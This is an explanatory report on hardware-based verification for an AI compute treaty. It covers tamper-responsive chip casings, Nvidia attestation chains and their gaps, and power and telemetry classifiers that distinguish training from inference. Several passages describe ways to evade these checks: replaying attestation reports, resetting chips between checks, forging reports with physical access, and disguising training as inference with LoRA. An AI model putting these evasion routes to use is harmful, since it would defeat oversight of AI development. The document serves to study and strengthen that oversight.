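A tamper-responsive casing usually has a conductive mesh in its walls. Electronics monitor the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if somebody drills through the mesh. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers or unusual temperatures, and a battery keeps them all running when the main power is off. After an alarm, the device erases its signing key so that an attacker can't use it to forge verdicts. It can also destroy the accelerator. Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip, which might work on existing accelerators.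 Another method uses antifuses, tiny switches that close permanently, but the chip's designer has to include them from the start. The most experimental option is to ignite a reactive material called nanothermite on the chip's surface.

A third design uses a physically unclonable function to derive the signing key from the physical properties of the mesh itself. Breaking the mesh then destroys the key, even without a battery. However, generating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the casing also has active sensors.

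Similar casings have protected the small processors that handle cryptographic keys for decades. In April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest American security rating for such devices, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably compromise even the best current casings, but they don't know how much it would cost per device, which is what matters for a treaty.

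**Cooling.** An accelerator produces far more heat than a cryptographic processor, up to 1,200 watts for one Blackwell chip. One option is to run the casing wall between the chip and its cooler, but then the wall must conduct heat very well. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues worked out the temperature drop across two centimetres of copper, for a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres:

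ΔT = (power ÷ area) × (thickness ÷ conductivity) = (700 ÷ 0.00082) × (0.02 ÷ 401) ≈ 42 °C

If the outside of the copper stayed at 20 °C, the chip would run at about 62 °C. A more powerful chip of the same size would need a thinner wall or colder surroundings. Alternatively, the casing could enclose the cooler too. Liquid coolant would either flow through the wall in pipes or circulate inside and pass its heat to a second loop outside. For air cooling, the wall could include a metal-coated foam that lets air through but gives a probe no straight path. Radio sensors would detect if anyone altered the foam.

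Accelerators break down often, but a casing is safest if nobody ever opens it. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have an interruption about once a month, though not every interruption would require a repair. Manufacturers could include spare chips in each casing, as they do with spare memory in solid-state drives. This would be easier in Nvidia's racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid networks, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Small casings waste less when a chip fails, but they take longer to design because they have to fit each accelerator model more closely.

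**Accidental disablement.** Some versions of the design treat a loss of power as an attack. The 2024 memo suggests a circuit that needs electricity to hold back the nanothermite, so that a dead battery would destroy the accelerator. This stops an attacker from unplugging the sensors, but careless storage or shipping could also destroy the accelerator. The accelerator's heat may also disturb the sensors' calibration. If one device in 1,000 gave a false alarm each year, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 of them a year. An enemy might also try to set off the alarms deliberately. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. For a treaty that only needs verdicts, erasing the key gives most of the benefit, and a false alarm would then require a replacement device or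 a new key without destroying the chip.

### How rivals could trust one processor

Like the nuclear instruments, the guarantee processor needs both certification and authentication. Petrie and Aarne's basic proposal is to publish the design and the checking software, then compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Reviewers could still miss a weakness in a published design, and experts have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle flaws in two American encryption standards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes that experts from rival states justify every design choice to one another. Aarne and Petrie think this could work with an existing open design for the processor, since mathematicians can verify much of its logic. The casing may need a new joint design, because no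 comparable method exists for proving that a physical barrier is sound.

Another option is to run the checks on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its structure is regular, so a scan might reveal an irregularity more easily. The parties could also choose among many configurations that do the same job, which makes it difficult for a factory to know where to plant a flaw.

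The parties could also buy processors from several manufacturers, put them in one device and run the same instructions on all of them. With three processors, the majority would decide. Aarne and Petrie describe a version for two rival blocs, in which each bloc makes one processor and the device locks down if their outputs differ. Forging a pass would then require a back door in both processors. Other countries could also trust the device if they believed the blocs weren't colluding. However, either bloc could shut the device down by making its own processor give a different output. Comparing outputs also wouldn't stop a processor from leaking secrets through its timing or radio emissions, since each processor has access to the workload.

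The two blocs could divide the work on the casing more simply, with each making the casings for the other's chips. Each would then have a strong incentive to make them hard to break. Aarne and Petrie don't think this would work for the processor, because a bloc could plant a flaw that restricted the other's chips.

### Flaws added in design or manufacture

Recent work suggests that scanning and testing won't be enough to trust a single processor. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, published in April 2026 by Ilhan, Withers and two co-authors, surveys ways to verify a chip during design and fabrication. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the survey concludes that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. Circuit blocks that chip designers buy from other companies may contain hidden functions. Changing the dopants, the impurities that determine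 how a transistor behaves, can sabotage a circuit while leaving its visible layout intact. An attacker could also replace the piece of silicon inside the finished package. An update after deployment can't fix any of these flaws.

A dopant change could escape a scan that compares only the layout. Voting among processors from rival makers would still help, because the rivals are unlikely to have planted the same flaw, but it would not catch a flaw in a design they share.

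A quick, non-destructive test for every chip would help. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), a study with US Defense Department funding, finds that companies assembling critical systems have no practical way to screen incoming chips at the necessary scale and speed. It proposes measuring each chip's power draw and using a statistical model to flag unusual behaviour, without relying on any security feature inside the chip.

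Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a proposed gateway device, which would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and record hashes of all traffic in and out. No processor in it would need to be trusted by both sides. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without any electronics, would let the prover see exactly what the verifier receives and check that it contains only the correct hashes. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

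The gateway only gathers evidence. A separate facility would later rerun selected workloads and check them against the rules, and both sides would have to trust that facility not to leak secrets or falsify results. This is a smaller problem than trusting a device on every chip, since one guarded building is easier to watch. The design also assumes that the gateway is the data centre's only connection to the outside, which requires physical monitoring of the whole site.

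### Making, holding and inspecting the devices

Aarne and Petrie's plan for a treaty divides the work among parties so that none could secretly corrupt it. An international body would set the standard and oversee production, with staff or observers from member states.

| Stage | Who does the work | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Design | experts from the rival states | open review of each choice |
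| Manufacture | chip factories, with cameras and a resident observer from each major bloc | machines that make only the approved design without special permission |
| Testing | the international body, member states or both, but not the manufacturer | random assignment of chips to test sites |
| Use | the chip's owner | a registry, surprise inspections, cameras and logs of when the device was off |
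| Disposal | a trusted facility | verified destruction of failed devices |

The testers would closely examine perhaps one finished device in 1,000, checking that its self-destruct mechanism works and comparing its circuits with the design. If an attacker had added 1,000 compromised devices, the chance that the sample included at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 100 compromised devices, the chance would be only about 10%, and that many could be enough to exceed the strictest proposed ceiling. Random allocation to customers makes this attack harder, because a state that bought a tenth of all production would have to corrupt about 1,000 devices to receive 100 of them.

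The registry would record who owns each device and, ideally, where it is. Without that record, inspectors couldn't select devices at random, and a state could claim that missing chips were lost in transit. The body would also need to count the powerful chips that lack flexHEGs, keep them from accumulating in large clusters and retrofit some of them. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, since intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would likely notice a state or major company buying them in bulk. They expect participating states to keep spying on one another, as states did under nuclear treaties.

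The original proposal would have avoided most of this oversight. Aarne and Petrie think a flexHEG system could in theory work without a registry, but only if every device were perfectly tamper-proof, the rules blocked every violation and nobody could misuse chips outside the system. They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when states first come to rely on the technology.

### Abuse and cost

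A system that monitors the world's AI chips could be used for surveillance or political control. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge significant potential for abuse, but argue that a verification-only system would give governments no coercive power that they lack today. Aarne and Petrie add that owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. This reply is only partly convincing, because they also expect verification agreements to rely on the threat of punishment for those who don't verify, which would leave owners little real choice. The device would still limit what the authorities learn.

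Automatic enforcement is more dangerous because, if chips needed a licence to run, whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival company or country. Aarne and Petrie would spread this power, for example by accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that disabling a chip would require all of them to agree. Small clusters could still run anything, and personal devices would have no enforcement at all. Aarne and Petrie also argue that governments convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons would impose some form of oversight anyway, and that flexHEGs could make that oversight more private and more international. This argument won't persuade anyone who doubts the comparison, and they accept that major governments are unlikely to adopt the system unless they believe it.

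Petrie and Aarne also warn that a state could use the guarantee system to sabotage a rival's computations with subtle errors, much as the Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges. They would address this partly by building trust in the ways already described. A processor that only observes would have fewer ways to interfere than one that can block instructions.

Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% ordinarily, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with strong political support. Having each bloc duplicate the security components might raise the cost overhead from 5% to 10%, which Aarne and Petrie think could be acceptable under a treaty. These figures are guesses about a device that nobody has manufactured, and they exclude the cost of inspectors, factory observers and chips lost to false alarms.

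The delay may be a bigger problem than the expense. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEGs could arrive too late to matter, and recommend keeping inspections, whistleblower rewards and intelligence work available in case that happens. They also acknowledge that flexHEGs might be unnecessary if the main rivals trusted one another enough to accept simpler checks that are less secure or less private.

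## Remote attestation in Nvidia's confidential computing

Nobody has built a complete flexHEG device, but Nvidia already sells data-centre GPUs that include one part of the idea, signed reports. These reports belong to a set of features called confidential computing, which Nvidia introduced with the H100. The features protect a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the machines, and remote attestation lets the customer confirm that the protection is on before sending any secrets.

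The security specialist Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this kind of hardware lets different parties run the chip, secure it, and control the data. Under a treaty, the prover would both run the chips and own the secrets, so hiding data from the operator would be pointless. The verifier, a foreign state relying on the report, would instead need to know that the prover hadn't altered the checker.

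### The IETF roles

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard attestation vocabulary of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. An attester produces evidence about its own state, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to make a decision. An endorser vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements a good machine should produce.

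In IETF terminology, the verifier is usually software or an online service. A treaty's verifier is the state that needs convincing, which the IETF calls the relying party, although that state could also run the attestation service itself.

| IETF role | Nvidia's cloud system | A compute treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | the rented GPU and the customer's protected virtual machine | the prover's GPU and a protected virtual machine containing the checker |
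| Endorser | Nvidia for the GPU, Intel or AMD for the main processor | the chips' manufacturers |
| Reference value provider | Nvidia for GPU firmware and drivers | the manufacturers for their firmware, both states for the checker |
| Verifier | Nvidia's attestation service or software that the customer runs | a service that the rival state or an international body runs |
| Relying party | the customer | the rival state |

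Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, from trust, which is a choice someone makes about that system. Attestation provides evidence of trustworthiness, but at each link of the chain the rival state must still decide whether to trust someone.

### The chain, link by link

The chain of trust starts with the device identity key, a secret key that Nvidia burns into fuses in each GPU and issues a certificate for. Nvidia publishes few specifications, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, used patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages to work out how the H100 uses the key. They concluded that only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. A treaty verifier must also trust that nobody at Nvidia or the factory kept a copy, and that Nvidia has never certified a key that isn't inside a GPU.

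At startup, secure boot allows the GPU to run only firmware with a valid Nvidia signature. Permanent code in one small processor checks that processor's firmware, and on some boards an external controller checks it too. The first processor then checks the next one's firmware, and so on. A valid signature shows that Nvidia approved the firmware, so the verifier must trust Nvidia's judgement and its control of the signing key.

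Secure boot doesn't show a distant party which approved version is running. The GPU therefore also measures its firmware and settings, which means computing their hashes. In layered attestation, as Birkholz and colleagues describe it, each layer measures the next before starting it and stores the result where the next layer can't change it. Trusted Platform Modules, the security chips in many ordinary computers, do this with registers that software can extend but never overwrite. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, gives the rule:

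new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Changing any component or the loading order changes the final value.

The H100 also derives the attestation key that signs its reports from its fused secret and some of the firmware measurements, so changing that firmware changes the key. No earlier layer measures the permanent code that starts the process, so the verifier has to trust Nvidia's account of that code.

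The rival state sends a random number, called a challenge, so that the prover can't reuse an old report. The IETF design also allows timestamps or identifiers that change at intervals, but the two states would then have to agree on a trustworthy clock or source of identifiers.

The signed report contains the challenge, 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the firmware and driver versions. Five certificates connect the signature to Nvidia. They cover the attestation key, the device identity key, the authority that provisioned the device, the GPU model and Nvidia's root key. The GPU supplies the first two and the driver supplies the rest. Because a corrupted driver could supply a false root certificate, the checking software replaces it with its own copy. Whoever controls Nvidia's root key could create valid certificates for GPUs that don't exist.

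The software then looks up the firmware and driver versions and downloads signed files from Nvidia that list the correct hashes. Outsiders can confirm that the hashes match but may not know exactly what they cover. One developer posted the question *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* on Nvidia's forum. Independent checking software also lags behind. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that Trustee, an open-source attestation service, did not fully support the measurements in reports from the H200, the H100's successor.

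The last step is to decide what to do with the attestation results. Nvidia's service returns them separately in a signed token, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists results for whether the challenge matched and whether the measurements agreed with the reference files. A cloud customer who is satisfied with the results can switch the GPU into its ready state. In one setup that Nvidia documents, a separate service releases decryption keys only to a machine whose evidence passes. A treaty verifier would use these results to decide whether to believe the checker's verdict, and it would have to write its policy for borderline results in advance.

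The main processor (CPU) has its own attestation chain. The customer's programs run in a confidential virtual machine, which Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV isolates from the rest of the computer. The CPU signs a report containing a hash of the software that the virtual machine started with, which under a treaty would include the checker. According to Intel's documentation, the GPU's trust model relies on the CPU's TEE, so a treaty verifier must trust both Nvidia and the CPU's manufacturer. *EnclaveX* also attests an individual application inside the virtual machine, adding about 1% overhead, which suggests that a separate report on the checker would add little.

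### A manufacturer under one party's law

Nvidia certifies the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values, answers queries about revoked certificates and offers the service that appraises the evidence. Its documentation, *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*, labels this service the safest option. That makes sense for a cloud customer, whose main worry is the cloud company, but it doesn't help a state that worries about Nvidia.

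Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American companies. If the United States were the prover, its government might secretly order Nvidia to certify a key held in a government laboratory, or to sign special firmware and publish a matching reference value. Every link in the chain would then pass verification. None of the sources gives evidence that this has happened, but a Chinese verifier couldn't rule it out from the attestation reports.

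If China were the prover and used Nvidia chips, an American verifier would worry less about Nvidia helping China to cheat. China would instead fear that Nvidia could revoke the chips' certificates and make a compliant data centre fail attestation. The existing certificate chain therefore serves an American verifier much better than a Chinese one.

Chinese-made chips wouldn't remove the asymmetry. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for confidential computing on Huawei's Ascend AI chips without having to trust the CPU. If American data centres used Nvidia chips and Chinese ones used Huawei's, each prover's reports would depend on a company under that prover's own law, which is the worst arrangement for both verifiers.

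Giving the IETF roles to different organisations would help somewhat. An international body could run the attestation service, and both states could keep a public list of accepted firmware hashes so that Nvidia couldn't quietly introduce a special version. Intel already offers a service that checks Nvidia GPUs locally, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. The international body could store its own copies of the reference files. These measures wouldn't address a copied key or a hidden function in the silicon, which need the joint design and inspection that flexHEG researchers propose. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) concludes that attestation changes where trust is placed but doesn't remove the need for it.

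### Revocation, replay and elapsed time

**Revocation.** A certificate can become unsafe after Nvidia issues it, for instance if somebody extracts the key, so the checking software asks Nvidia about the status of each device certificate. Nvidia's *API Documentation* treats a random challenge in this query as optional, and its sample command omits it. Without a challenge, somebody who controls the network could resend an old answer that marked a certificate as good, at least until that answer expires.

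Firmware can become unsafe too. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a missing check that might let an administrator of the host computer compromise the integrity of a confidential virtual machine on some processors. Firmware with this flaw is still genuine and signed by AMD, so a treaty would need a deadline after which reports from such versions fail. A long deadline would give a cheat time to exploit the flaw, but if the deadline were short, an honest data centre that was slow to update could fail.

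Some verification designs use machines without a network connection, which can't query Nvidia. The prover would have to send the evidence out for the rival state to check. That might suit a treaty anyway, since the rival would see the evidence itself and not only Nvidia's conclusion.

A random challenge prevents replay of old reports only if the attestation service compares the number in the report with the number it sent. Sokolov tested this on Project Veraison, an open-source implementation of the IETF's verifier. He recorded a valid report from an emulated Trusted Platform Module and resubmitted it in a new session. The software still gave it the best rating, and its output repeated the new challenge, which hid the missing comparison. A one-line change and a new policy rule made the software reject the old report. Veraison's two schemes for Trusted Platform Modules had this gap, but the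 three other schemes he audited, including the one for AMD's SEV-SNP, did not. The emulation doesn't weaken the finding much, because the fault was in the checking software. Nvidia's results include a field showing whether the challenge matched, but the relying party still has to check it. Treaty partners could test their own service by sending it old reports.

Even a fresh attestation report describes the machine at only one moment. If an attacker breaks into the virtual machine an hour later, the measurements taken at startup don't change. Session keys close part of this gap. At startup, the H100 and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it to protect their communication. A GPU that the operator swaps in later won't have those keys. Resetting the GPU through its security processor deletes the keys, and a change to the confidential mode takes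 effect only after a reset.

A treaty could build on this by requiring an unbroken session and a new attestation after every interruption. Otherwise, the prover might pass a check, reset the chips, train without the checker and restore everything before the next check. With daily checks, 10,000 H100s at peak speed could perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP

between one check and the next, which is 86% of the strictest proposed ceiling. Frequent checks at unpredictable times would shrink this gap, but hardware faults also interrupt sessions, so honest provers would often have to explain a break.

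### From one GPU to eight

The first confidential computing software for the H100 limited each virtual machine to one GPU, so Gu and colleagues' eight-GPU test machine could use only one GPU in this mode. Nvidia then added Protected PCIe, a mode that gives a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but, for performance reasons, leaves the NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted. Anyone who can tap those links could read or alter the data.

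The Blackwell generation also encrypts NVLink. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a server with eight B300 GPUs that its operator can divide into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight. Two GPUs in a group exchanged data at 510 gigabytes a second, and two pairs ran at once with neither visible to the other. Groups of four started correctly, but Yin and Wang did not run full workloads on them, and a software bug kept them from testing a group of eight. A month later, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, reported running inference and training on eight B200s with encrypted links.

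Both studies tested only a single server, so neither measured the network connections between servers that a training run on thousands of chips would need. The table gives the performance lost when confidential computing is on.

| Work | Hardware | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication inside the GPU | one B300 | 0.2% |
| Sustained data transfer from CPU to GPU | one B300 | 80% |
| Inference at a limited rate of requests | B300 | 1.1% |
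| Inference under heavy load, default settings | B300 | 13–27% |
| Inference with well-configured software | four or eight B200s | 1.5–3% |
| Training | eight B200s | 10–13% |

Protection has almost no effect on the speed of arithmetic because the GPU blocks outside access to its memory and doesn't have to encrypt the data there. The slowdown comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one instruction package to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In a synthetic test with about 181 packages per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling all the packages into one reduced the ratio to 1.04.

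This explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about inference. Ordinary AI software sends many small messages because they normally add little delay. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single setting. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Most of their results come from single runs because they had limited time with the B300 server.

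The 10–13% performance loss in training matters most for a compute treaty, and software changes may not reduce it much. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to encrypted traffic between GPUs. The loss is larger than Petrie and Aarne guessed developers would accept under ordinary regulation. Asad and Grunseid measured it on models with roughly 40 billion parameters, and a large cluster that communicates more could lose more. They also assumed the system was secure and measured only the performance loss.

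### What a report leaves out

The GPUs in a B300 server communicate through switch chips. A program called Fabric Manager, which runs outside the customer's virtual machine, sets the routing tables that determine where traffic can go. According to Yin and Wang, a customer can check the CPU's evidence, each GPU's report and the apparent health of the links. The customer can't verify which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the operator configured it or what the routing tables contain.

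Under a treaty, the operator under inspection is the prover, so it would control the map of which chips work together. The verifier could have a valid report for every GPU in a server and still lack attested evidence of how the GPUs were connected. The IETF design includes a model for this, the composite device, such as a router whose main module collects evidence from all the others. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that can attest to its own software, and signing the routing state.

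Gu and colleagues found further gaps in the path between the CPU and GPU, and reported their findings to Nvidia. With protection on, they read the H100's entire 16-megabyte control region from the host, four bytes at a time. Almost every location returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values whose purpose Nvidia hasn't published. The contents of commands to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but some of the accompanying bookkeeping data was not, and an operator might use it to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The main danger of such gaps for a cloud customer may be a data leak, but a treaty verifier would care more about interference, because a prover might try to make the GPU do something other than what the checker recorded.

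The largest omission from a GPU report is the workload. The report can show that the hardware is genuine and runs Nvidia's firmware, but a prover could use confidential computing for forbidden training and obtain valid GPU reports throughout. The virtual machine's own report helps only if the verifier recognises the software it covers. The treaty would have to require the checker in every virtual machine, and the checker would need access to enough of the workload to determine whether it complies.

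Researchers are trying to extend attestation to cover the model as well as the machine. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a way to attest properties of large generative models with Intel's TDX and an H100. In one of Sokolov's experiments, a security chip, again emulated, signed a report covering the startup software and a stand-in for a model file. The checking program accepted the original file, flagged a swapped one as a mismatch and rejected an old report as expired. Sokolov notes that many real deployments don't measure the model.

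### A host that owns the building

SecurityWeek reported that in 2025, researchers with physical access to servers forged attestation reports that passed verification. The researchers said this also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, because it depends on the CPU.

Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the finding doesn't change that position, and AMD said in its bulletin that it planned no mitigations. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model covers an attacker who removes a GPU or intercepts its traffic to the CPU, but excludes sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip's package. *PAL\*M* also excludes physical attacks on the hardware, even swapping one GPU for another.

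Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is easier to defend for a commercial cloud, where the operator has contracts and a reputation to protect and the customer mainly fears hackers or a dishonest employee. That defense doesn't apply to a treaty, where the prover owns the building and can work on a machine for months. An attestation from an unsupervised server there is therefore weak evidence if the state is determined to cheat.

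Tying each key to one machine would still make cheating harder. A registry of processor identities would stop a prover from using one stolen key to forge reports for many servers. To misreport a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, the prover would then have to compromise 1,250 servers. Inspectors would need a reasonable chance of noticing, but manufacturers don't design commercial servers to preserve evidence of tampering by their owners. Cameras, surprise visits and a secure enclosure around the processors would supply some of that evidence.

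Thiergart and colleagues reached a similar conclusion while studying how an AI company could protect its models from a foreign state. They consider attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. To defend against such attackers, they want accelerators that protect their own memory without relying on the CPU, verify the code they run and resist physical tampering. They found that current commercial chips don't meet these requirements, and that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification still depend on the CPU's TEE. They urge AI companies to approach chipmakers while a new design is still at the architecture stage, because these features take years to develop and buyers can't influence the design afterwards.

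## Telling training from other work on a single chip

An attestation report can prove that a GPU is genuine without showing whether it is training a model or running inference. Many proposed treaty rules would limit large training runs and leave inference mostly alone. Researchers have tried to identify a chip's work from physical signs such as power draw and memory use, which reveal little about the model or the data. Their best methods are right about 97–98% of the time on mostly familiar kinds of work. Some ways of disguising the work cut the detection rate below 50%, and even a perfect identification wouldn't show how many other chips were working on the same job.

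### Similar arithmetic

Training and inference are hard to tell apart because both consist mostly of multiplying matrices. Each training step runs data through the model (the forward pass), works out how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and changes the weights (the optimizer update). Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. But a verifier who doesn't know how much text the chip processed can't use this ratio directly.

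Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, isn't enough on its own to distinguish training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. They chose configurations likely to be hard cases, and 101 of them (35%) had an intensity in the range typical of training.

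The result depended on the kind of inference. A language model first processes all the words of a prompt at once, a step called prefill. In 32-bit arithmetic, prefill had almost the same intensity as training. The model then writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, which is called decoding. Its intensity was different because memory speed limits it. An ordinary data centre would have a different mix of work from this set of hard cases, but a rule based on intensity alone would still wrongly flag many honest operators. More successful methods use changes in the work over time.

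### Counters inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's management software can take from any recent GPU. The readings cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over the PCIe connection. The software takes them once a second without slowing the chip, and the readings contain no code, weights or training data.

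The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were of other kinds, such as rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idling. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each and fitted a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. On runs they had not used for fitting, the program classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

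With a 3.06% error rate, about 306 of 10,000 chips doing only permitted work would be falsely flagged in any given window. A verifier could require stronger evidence before flagging a chip, but would then miss more training. The rarer violations are, the less likely a given flag is to be correct.

The classifier also worked on hardware it hadn't been fitted to. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy never fell below 99.4%. It worked much less well when they fitted it to a single GPU model, especially when that was a consumer chip and they tested it on a data-centre chip.

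Of the 867 training runs, 421 were deliberately disguised. Over five rounds, the researchers invented ways to make training resemble other work, then refitted the classifier to catch them. The disguises belonged to 20 families, and refitting on examples of a family always brought detection of that family to 100%. A treaty verifier would worry more about an unanticipated disguise, so the researchers also withheld one family at a time from the fitting and tested the classifier on it.

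| Disguised training | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Families included in the fitting | 100% |
| All 20 families, each withheld in turn | 92.2% on average |
| The 18 families designed without inside knowledge of the classifier | 95.2% on average |
| Four families spread across several GPUs | at least 99.6% |
| Full fine-tuning by an attacker who had studied the classifier | 87.4% |
| Low-rank adaptation by an attacker who had studied the classifier | 42.6% |

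Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Its updates are small and brief, so they are easier to hide among inference. Rahman and Tajdari describe an attacker with inside knowledge as a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. Under a treaty, the prover might normally have this knowledge, because experts from both states would read the checker's source code before accepting its verdicts. The verifier could keep the fitted classifier secret, but then the prover could not tell whether it was fair.

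The results for several GPUs are more encouraging. Large training runs need many chips, and the traffic between them leaves traces in each chip's readings. But the largest system tested was one server with eight GPUs, and the classifier still needs a way to handle the much larger clusters a treaty would cover.

All of these results assume that the counter readings are genuine. A prover who controls the computer could report invented numbers, or replay old ones from a permitted workload. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a signed channel to the verifier, and secure boot for the monitoring program. The guarantee processor in a flexHEG could provide all three.

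### A probe on the power cable

An external instrument removes the need to trust the chip's own readings. In a small check on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall. Some disguises kept the main processor so busy that the rest of the computer drew 180–230 watts, which the GPU's counters did not register. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work.

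Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured much closer to the chip, using a Rogowski coil clamped around the power cables of one H200. The coil senses changes in current through their magnetic field. They recorded 930 genuine five-second traces, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on models left out of the fitting. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55%.

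The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. Memory speed limits this phase, so the chip briefly draws less current. The probe took about 10 million samples a second, but keeping just one sample in 256 reduced accuracy only from about 97% to 95%, so a verifier could probably use simpler equipment.

The researchers then recorded 680 traces of training that they had disguised as inference in four different ways. For three of the disguises, a classifier fitted to the other kinds detected at least 99% of the traces. For the fourth, LoRA updates hidden among inference, it detected between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in current during an update raised detection to at least 98%. Because they set the rule's threshold to cause no extra false alarms on their genuine recordings, that result is not evidence that it would cause none elsewhere. They also designed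 the rule after seeing the disguise, and a new disguise may not produce the same dip.

Across the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp list the slowdown, the disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. A run that loses 69% of its speed takes more than three times as long. LoRA also limits what the model can learn, because most of the model's weights stay fixed. These drawbacks could deter a prover racing a rival, but a state with spare chips might accept them.

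**Comparing the two studies.** Gargiulo and Kulp misreport one of Rahman and Tajdari's results. They give 98.2% as the average accuracy on withheld families of disguise, including those by attackers with inside knowledge, but the correct figure is 92.2%. The 98.2% comes from nearly all the runs pooled together, including disguised runs of kinds that the classifier had been fitted to. They report the 42.6% result correctly. Rahman and Tajdari published three months earlier and don't mention the probe study. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, gives the main results of both studies correctly.

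The comparison of the two methods remains uncertain even with the right numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the probe's faster readings make training much harder to disguise, citing the higher detection rate for hidden LoRA. But the two teams used different GPUs and different versions of the disguise, and only Rahman and Tajdari's attackers had studied the classifier. Nobody has yet recorded the same disguised runs with both methods.

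### Checking for declared work

Kimpson took the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published and tested them on new recordings, also from an H200. The one fitted without examples of disguised training completely missed a training run that shared the chip with inference. The one fitted with such examples caught that run but also labelled every window of prefill as training. A verifier could not have predicted from the classifiers themselves which mistake each would make.

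Kimpson's alternative is to record the chip doing its declared work and flag anything that looks different, which requires no examples of training. The experiment used 23.4 hours of current recordings, and the declared work consisted of prefill, decoding and idling. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

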